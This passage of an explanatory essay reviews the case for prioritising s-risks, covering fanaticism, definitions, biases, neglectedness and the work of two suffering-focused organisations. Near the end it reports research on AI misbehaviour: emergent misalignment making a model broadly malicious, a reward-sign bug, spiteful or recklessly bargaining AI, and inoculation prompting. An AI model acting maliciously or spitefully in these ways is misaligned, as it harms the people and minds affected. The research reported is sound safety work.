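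Vinding thinks a broad strategy might reduce more suffering in total than a focus on the worst outcomes, even if it did less about the very worst scenarios. If more people cared about reducing suffering, they could work against many sources of it at once, and each source may have some easy opportunities that nobody has taken. He claims only that this is possible, and he doesn't estimate how the two strategies compare.

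His argument from ignorance is stronger. He compares choosing a scenario to drawing one of a hundred tickets in the hope of getting the longest. If we know little about the tickets, we will probably draw the wrong one, and the worst source of future suffering may be something nobody has thought of. In a footnote, Baumann credits Vinding with the similar point that one can believe extreme outcomes dominate and still reject a wager on any particular scenario. The claim that the worst futures matter most is therefore separate from the claim that we know which ones they are, though the two are easily confused.

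### Pascal's mugger

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm can lead to strange conclusions. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* illustrates this with a stranger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for 100 dollars and promises an infinite sum in return the next day. If there is any chance that the stranger is honest, the expected gain is infinite, yet handing over the money seems foolish. Baumann acknowledges in the 2020 essay that there is a fine line between taking expected values seriously and reasoning in this way.

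Rozas thinks Baumann overlooks the problem philosophers call *fanaticism* in his later book, *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). If expected value is all that counts, an s-risk with any probability above zero should become our top priority, provided it is bad enough. Most people find this very hard to accept, but Rozas admits that nobody has yet found a good alternative, and suggests working on s-risks that are less severe but more likely.

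The essay already allows for this with its looser standard for an s-risk, which requires plausible scenarios but not very extreme ones. Rozas also reports that Baumann's book puts the probability of s-risks at one in a thousand or higher. People routinely take precautions against dangers less likely than that, so a person who accepts the figure is not in Pascal's position with the mugger.

But that figure is the probability of the catastrophe, and one person's chance of preventing it is much smaller. If the risk is one in a thousand and a career's work removes a millionth of it, the chance that the career prevents a catastrophe is one in a billion. Voters and campaigners against nuclear war have a similarly small chance of changing the outcome, and few people call them fanatics. Whether this is a good defence depends on whether one should judge an individual's contribution alone or as part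 of what many people do together.

One could ignore very small probabilities, but this requires a cut-off, and any choice between one in a million and one in a trillion seems arbitrary. The result also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. With a cut-off of one in a billion, one would ignore a one-in-a-thousand risk entirely if it were divided into ten million equally likely scenarios.

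In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unpalatable properties. It may recommend giving up a guaranteed benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may allow people to pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

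Giving up expected value would not necessarily weaken the case for focusing on the worst outcomes, either. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* defends a risk-sensitive decision theory that gives bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does. A person who reasons this way has more reason than Baumann to guard against the worst futures. People who disregard small probabilities therefore have more reason to reject the essay's third premise than people who are merely cautious.

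### Which futures count, and how likely they are

Rozas also objects to Baumann's definition of s-risks. There is no obvious place to draw the line between hurting a finger tomorrow, which is clearly not an s-risk, and suffering spread across a galaxy, which clearly is. Rozas thinks a definition that leaves out factory farming is too restrictive, and would count any possible future with substantial suffering.

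Defining s-risks to include today's farms would make the term easier to apply to cases people care about, but would remove much of its purpose. The worst-case focus is a claim about futures far worse than today's, and this definition wouldn't distinguish them from the present. The term's vagueness is also a smaller problem than Rozas suggests. The calculation of expected suffering doesn't depend on whether a future counts as an s-risk, so a borderline case matters about as much either way.

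Rozas's other objection to the definition is harder to answer. Suppose a civilisation fills the universe with lives that are wonderful except for a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation. With enough people, the total suffering is astronomical, so this future counts as a serious s-risk. Rozas considers replacing total suffering with average wellbeing or with the number of lives that are bad overall, but says that these measures also have unpalatable implications.

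Max Daniel's definition in *S-risks* (2017), a Center on Long-Term Risk talk to effective altruists, excludes the example because it requires severe suffering. The organisation later changed the definition. According to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, the published talk now describes s-risks as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. Gloor defended the change, partly because he did not want to suggest that a utopia with occasional headaches was something to prevent.

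Gloor's definition is stricter, since a future may contain far more suffering than Earth's history and still not count as an s-risk. It also makes the label depend on how much suffering one expects. A pessimist who expects a million times today's suffering might not count a catastrophe a thousand times as bad as the present, while an optimist would. The definition also includes part of the third premise. DiGiovanni notes that if no small set of factors accounted for a large part of expected suffering, we would not expect single events to be cosmically significant. The future might then contain a great deal of suffering but no s-risks in Gloor's sense.

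Much of the disagreement about probability comes from how people define s-risks. *S-risks*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that some future suffering is very likely and that it could vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. But the organisation guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself, which is partly why it concentrates on extinction. It adds that the probability is hard to know because so few people have studied s-risks.

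People who work on s-risks also disagree about how likely they are. Daniel argued in his talk that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, whereas DiGiovanni says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. DiGiovanni points to the lack of direct evidence and notes that most intelligent agents want things other than more suffering. But he also notes that technological progress gives powerful agents greater means to cause suffering while pursuing other goals.

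The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the probability of astronomical suffering is too high to neglect, mainly because there are many separate routes to it. If digital minds turned out to be impossible, animal exploitation and oppressive governments could still cause it. Ten independent routes with a probability of one in a thousand each would add up to about 1 per cent. This is a good reason not to dismiss the whole category just because one scenario sounds like science fiction. But it doesn't establish a figure, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of each route.

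## Biases, neglectedness and how the s-risk community responded

The case for prioritising s-risks multiplies a vast number of future beings by a great deal of suffering and a probability that is small but not tiny. People who distrust such calculations often prefer *cluster thinking*, which means considering many separate arguments and limiting each one's influence on the conclusion. Suppose one argument implies that s-risk work is a million times as valuable as ordinary charity, while nine others imply that it is about equally valuable. The average of the ten estimates is about 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from the first. A cluster thinker would limit the first argument to roughly a tenth of the influence on the conclusion, and would suspect a mistake in it because its estimate is so far from the others.

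Baumann accepts that there are many intuitive reasons to reject strong longtermism, the view that work for the far future is orders of magnitude more important than work for the present. He says similar arguments apply to a focus on worst cases. But he doubts that cluster thinking counts against s-risks overall. Few people apply expected value to moral questions or believe that future beings matter as much as present ones, so conclusions based on those ideas will seem odd to most people whether or not they are true. He adds that few people have the skills and motivation for s-risk research, so those who do may achieve more in that field than elsewhere.

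Neither point would do much to persuade a cluster thinker. The first gives a reason to discount the feeling of oddness, but Baumann adds that people who are highly confident in these ideas should arguably follow them to their conclusions. Cluster thinking is meant to guard against that kind of confidence. The second point helps some people choose a career, but it gives no reason to think s-risks are larger or more likely.

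### Biases in both directions

Very bad futures are depressing to think about, and preventing them is less inspiring than building a utopia or helping people today. Baumann therefore suspects that wishful thinking leads some people to dismiss s-risks. Optimism bias may also make them underestimate future catastrophes, but pessimism bias exists too, and he says it is unclear in which direction people are biased overall.

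Baumann is more definite about *proportion dominance*, the tendency to feel that helping 10 people out of 10 matters more than helping 10 out of 100. Similarly, reducing suffering from 10 units to 0 feels more worthwhile than reducing it from 100 to 90, though both remove 10 units. The distortion can be much larger when the stakes are astronomical. Cutting a million units of suffering by 0.1% would remove 1,000 units, yet it would seem a smaller achievement than removing the only unit in a milder future. Baumann thinks that this bias and a general insensitivity to scale turn people against the worst-case focus. That is plausible if suffering simply adds up, but someone who sees special value in a world with no suffering may prefer going from 10 units to 0 without making a mistake.

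The illusion of control biases people towards s-risk work, because it leads them to overestimate their influence over the long-term future. *Belief digitisation*, the habit of treating an assumption as certain once it seems plausible, can have the same effect. In one scenario, software becomes sentient, does useful work, belongs to owners who don't care how it fares, and spreads to other planets. If each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 41 per cent chance, but someone who rounds each step up to certainty will treat the whole scenario as certain. The same habit could make an optimist sure that future people will abolish suffering, since that also requires several things to go right.

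In a footnote, Baumann also suggests that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics can make worst-case risks feel more real. On this interpretation, reality splits into branches with different outcomes, so some very bad futures would actually occur, and the task would be to make them occur in fewer branches. Thinking this way may correct a tendency to take risks less seriously than actual suffering, but it gives no reason to think that the bad branches are common.

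Lukas Gloor, who worked on s-risks at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), later described a bias stemming from how the field began, in a February 2023 post listed on the Effective Altruism Forum's *S-risk* page. Most charitable research starts with a known problem and looks for a remedy, but Gloor and his colleagues started with a class of outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, then searched for the most likely and most severe examples. That approach invites confirmation bias and the *winner's curse*. For example, suppose that ten scenarios each have a true probability of one in a thousand, and that estimates of them can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The researchers will probably have badly overestimated the probability of whichever scenario looks most likely.

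A list of biases can't settle whether people worry too much or too little about s-risks, because nobody has measured how strong each bias is in this setting. Most of the biases that lead people to neglect s-risks affect the general public, whereas the illusion of control and the winner's curse affect specialists more. So one could consistently believe that the public gives s-risks too little attention and that researchers trust their own scenarios too much.

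### Few workers now, perhaps many later

Effective altruists usually look for neglected problems, because the first people to work on a problem can take the best opportunities. S-risks seem neglected, since 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing them. But Baumann points out that future efforts count too, so if many people will work on s-risks before any such catastrophe could happen, the problem is less neglected than it looks.

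Counting future work could greatly lower the estimated value of an extra year's work now. Suppose that each doubling of the total effort achieves the same amount, so that the value of an extra year's work is inversely proportional to the total. If the field has had 1,000 years of work and later generations will add another 99,000, an extra year is worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if no more work followed. This calculation treats early and late work as interchangeable, which is wrong if early work can prevent a lock-in or bring in the later workers.

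Baumann adds that people in the future will help reduce s-risks only if they care about them. He distinguishes outcomes that are bad for everyone from those that matter only to a minority. In a Malthusian future, where the population grows until almost everyone lives at subsistence level, nearly everyone has a reason to want change. If the victims are animals or sentient software, only people who care strongly about such beings will object. This second kind of s-risk is therefore more likely to remain neglected, which strengthens the case for working on it now.

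He also notes that causes competing with s-risks, such as helping wild animals and invertebrates, may be neglected too. DiGiovanni points out that many people try to reduce political polarisation because they want better government, and that this may reduce s-risks even though few of them have heard the term. Counting only self-described s-risk workers would miss this work.

### Who is best placed to do the work

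Baumann thinks that s-risk research often requires abstract reasoning across several disciplines and a strong drive to work out how best to reduce suffering. Few people have both, so those who do arguably have a comparative advantage in s-risk work, meaning that they give up less by doing it than other people would. He adds that the field also needs people for less theoretical work.

Gloor's 2023 post challenges part of this. He argues that people came to s-risks because of their values, so there was no particular reason to expect them to have the right skills for direct work. In his view, the most promising direct measures against AI-related s-risks depend on how the most powerful future AI systems are built and trained. AI alignment researchers, who try to make such systems pursue the goals people intend, know more about this than the s-risk community did. He urged alignment researchers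 not to assume that s-risk specialists were already handling everything.

Gloor's argument depends on his reply to the objection that nobody can steer the distant future. He says that an agent with stable goals pursues them in many different circumstances, so someone who shapes those goals doesn't need to predict the circumstances. His examples include preventing the development of AI systems with malevolent or antisocial motives, and of powerful systems with so little to lose that they would bargain recklessly. He concedes that it may be too early to design safeguards, but says that alignment researchers would then at least be the first to notice when the work became feasible.

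The two positions are closer than they appear. Gloor addresses alignment researchers who enjoy thinking about the big picture, which is also the talent Baumann describes. Gloor's claim covers only s-risks that AI systems cause directly, and excludes futures in which humans stay in control but care too little about other minds. Knowing how to train a neural network is of little help with those futures. Gloor is more persuasive about who should design technical safeguards, while Baumann's account better fits deciding which risks to study.

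### Does AI safety work help?

If alignment research already reduced s-risks, there would be less need for separate work on them. In October 2021 Michael St Jules asked on the forum why any particular piece of AI safety work should reduce s-risks more than it increases them. The question is on the *S-risk* page and drew 19 comments.

The respondent who argued most fully that safety work helps began with the danger of creating a powerful system with arbitrary goals. Such a system might have wants that are much harder to satisfy than human ones and might behave unexpectedly towards other agents. Training it could also involve a great deal of suffering. The respondent added that, because we understand the long run so poorly, the best plan is to reach a period of careful collective reflection, and that preventing an AI catastrophe makes this more likely. They admitted that people who have built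 careers in AI safety, including themselves, probably have a motive to believe that their work does good.

The second argument depends on the outcome of the reflection. DiGiovanni doubts that agents with ordinary human values would necessarily spare digital minds from suffering, and suggests such agents might even be especially inclined to spread sentient life. He also warns that better alignment could give a malevolent person reliable control over a powerful system.

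Another participant in the thread asked whether teaching machines human values makes the worst outcomes more likely, because a system that represents what people value also represents what they most want to avoid. Someone agreed in reply but said the situation was complicated. DiGiovanni calls this kind of failure a *near miss*. A system with goals unrelated to suffering has no reason to maximise it, but one trained to care about suffering might do so after a small error. A harmless case occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them. One response, *hyperexistential separation*, is to design systems so that no small error could make them pursue outcomes worse than death.

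DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks. Gloor agrees that its overall effect is unclear, but thinks this matters less than it seems to because AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruists stopped helping. Gloor also thinks altruists can combine alignment research with measures aimed directly at s-risks, so that their work as a whole reduces s-risks.

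He adds that alignment work probably has a smaller net effect than targeted measures, partly because the direction of its effect is uncertain. This is true of the expected effect, since possible harms and benefits partly cancel out, but the actual effect could still be large and bad. The proposed package is sound only if the targeted measures are strong enough to make up for that possibility, which nobody has shown. The package is still a better answer to St Jules than hoping that safety work in general will help.

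### Uptake of the essay

Baumann's own organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering, has made the most visible use of the essay. On 13 March 2024 its *The Reducing Suffering Podcast* released a 23-minute reading, introduced as "a popular post" from Baumann. That September the organisation began its first introductory fellowship, a free six-week online course. One of the eight topics listed in *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship* has the same title as the essay, and two others have the titles of Baumann's posts on risk factors and on how to reduce s-risks. The announcement gives no reading list, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

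The clearest use of the essay outside the organisation is in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 beginner's guide. DiGiovanni cites it, along with Gloor's earlier work, for the three premises, and organises his discussion of priorities around them. He also cites it for the claim that the suffering focus is partly moral and partly empirical. His first premise states that people can predictably improve the long-term future, which Baumann treats as an objection to answer. His third takes into account how tractable the worst outcomes are, which Baumann leaves to a footnote. DiGiovanni's version makes it clearer what a supporter has to show.

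80,000 Hours recommends Baumann's introduction, his typology and his book, but not the essay. The description of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Foundations Course* does not mention the essay either. That course concentrates on AI, as did an earlier fellowship from the center, which covered conflict between AI systems and risks from malevolent people.

The essay received little direct public discussion. As of April 2026, the forum's *S-risk* page listed more than a hundred posts, many by Baumann or about his work, but not the essay. People seem to have used it as an overview of the subject without debating it publicly.

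Baumann's book, *Avoiding the Worst*, attracted more discussion than the essay. Part II follows the essay's order. Chapters 3 to 5 cover whether to focus on the long-term future, on reducing suffering and on worst-case outcomes, and chapter 6 covers cognitive biases. The book's verdict sounds firmer than the essay's moderate one, as its description offers "strong reasons" to consider s-risk reduction a top priority. When Baumann announced the book on the forum in October 2022, he said that he was writing mainly for longtermist effective altruists and that no comprehensive introduction had existed before.

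The announcement received 27 comments. Several readers exchanged examples of fiction that had made s-risks vivid to them, including Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which a society uploads the dead into virtual hells to frighten the living into good behaviour. One reader praised a short comic about sadistic robots, but said that the most probable s-risks were by-products, as in factory farming, and would probably affect digital minds. The reader added that it would be very hard to make a moving comic about those. The comment illustrates how the most memorable scenarios can differ from the most likely ones, but it doesn't address the three premises. Rozas's review addresses them much more directly, with its objections to fanaticism and to the definition of s-risks, though it too is a response to the book.

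### From risk factors to proxies

Baumann had begun looking for risk factors before his essay called for more work on them. He posted *Risk factors for s-risks* in February 2019, and in April 2020 he and David Althaus published a long article on malevolent people in power. The article received 353 points and 96 comments, a larger response than anything else on the forum's *S-risk* page except one post that received more comments. Later posts on the forum examine how to measure malevolence (2024) and the long-term risks of ideological fanaticism (February 2026, also by Althaus). Malevolence has therefore become the most developed research topic among the risk factors.

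Teo Ajantaival took up the more general question of proxies in March 2025, in the forum post on challenges for s-risk reduction. He thinks the goal of reducing s-risks is poorly suited to human motivation because it is abstract, never complete and hard to measure, and because a person who succeeds may have nothing to show for it. He therefore recommends turning risk factors into *positive proxies*, things that people can build up over time. For example, people might try to increase a society's ability to reach compromises instead of trying to prevent hostility between powerful groups.

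His list of general proxies has five entries:

- a larger and healthier movement of people working on s-risks
- more concern for suffering
- more cooperation
- AI systems that fail safely and avoid escalating conflicts
- safeguards against malevolent people

He adds personal proxies such as good sleep, compassion and patience, which he thinks help people sustain the work. Ajantaival says there is no consensus on which proxies are best, and warns against pursuing one so hard that people lose sight of the real goal.

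Baumann wants proxies and gives measurability as one of the main reasons, but he offers no measure for any of the five. A society could become more cooperative without helping farmed animals, or even in ways that make exploiting them more efficient. The list is more tangible than "reduce s-risks" and gives people a place to start, but a donor would still not know how much a given improvement in cooperation reduces the risk.

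Ajantaival prefers proxies that people with other priorities can also support. He compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery whose outcomes include s-risks. Reducing s-risks improves the tickets we already have, which is worth doing whether or not one wants more of them. Baumann similarly remarks that "x-risk vs s-risk" is perhaps a false dichotomy. Although he had written much on s-risks, he wanted people to look for ways to steer the future in "robustly positive directions".

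However, the more people already want better institutions or less polarisation, the less neglected that work is, and the less difference an extra s-risk researcher is likely to make. Work on suffering in digital minds has fewer supporters and may therefore offer better opportunities. Even if the dichotomy between s-risks and other priorities is false in general, people dividing a budget still have to choose. They can agree that reducing s-risks is good, other things being equal, and still prefer to spend the money on preventing pandemics.

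### The two organisations in 2026

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has kept to the broad approach. In its strategic plan, it says it avoids focusing too narrowly on specific scenarios, such as a rapid takeover by a single AI system. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it set a target of $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff, and reported that all its funding came from individual donors. It scheduled a second s-risk fellowship for February 2026. In July and August it ran *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics*, a course on the moral case for prioritising suffering. The course had 50 to 60 places, about the number of people 80,000 Hours thinks work on s-risks worldwide, although only one of its six weeks was due to cover large-scale risks.

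The Center on Long-Term Risk works mainly on AI. According to its *Transparency* page, it began as a project of the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation, which ceased operations in 2025, and is now an independent charity in London. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors left that August. The other successor, Cook (2025), reported in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that these and other departures had reduced the center's community building, and sought $400,000 to hire researchers and a community coordinator.

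Its research has moved towards the technical work that Gloor recommended. Staff contributed to the original paper on *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious much more generally. Cook considers malicious AI personas especially worrying from an s-risk perspective. The team also led work on *inoculation prompting*, in which developers explicitly request the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. In unpublished research, the team has tested whether training AI systems on games in which one player's gain is another's loss makes them spiteful.

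A second line of research concerns *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before. For example, a system might be trained to care about a harmless substitute target, so that an opponent who carried out a threat against it would do no real damage. Cook wrote that the organisation was drafting proposals for AI companies and studying how its own interventions might backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk covers both lines of research in its *CLR Fundamentals Program*, an online course running from 20 November to 21 December 2026. The course description refers people interested in other kinds of s-risk to the Center for Reducing Suffering's fellowship.
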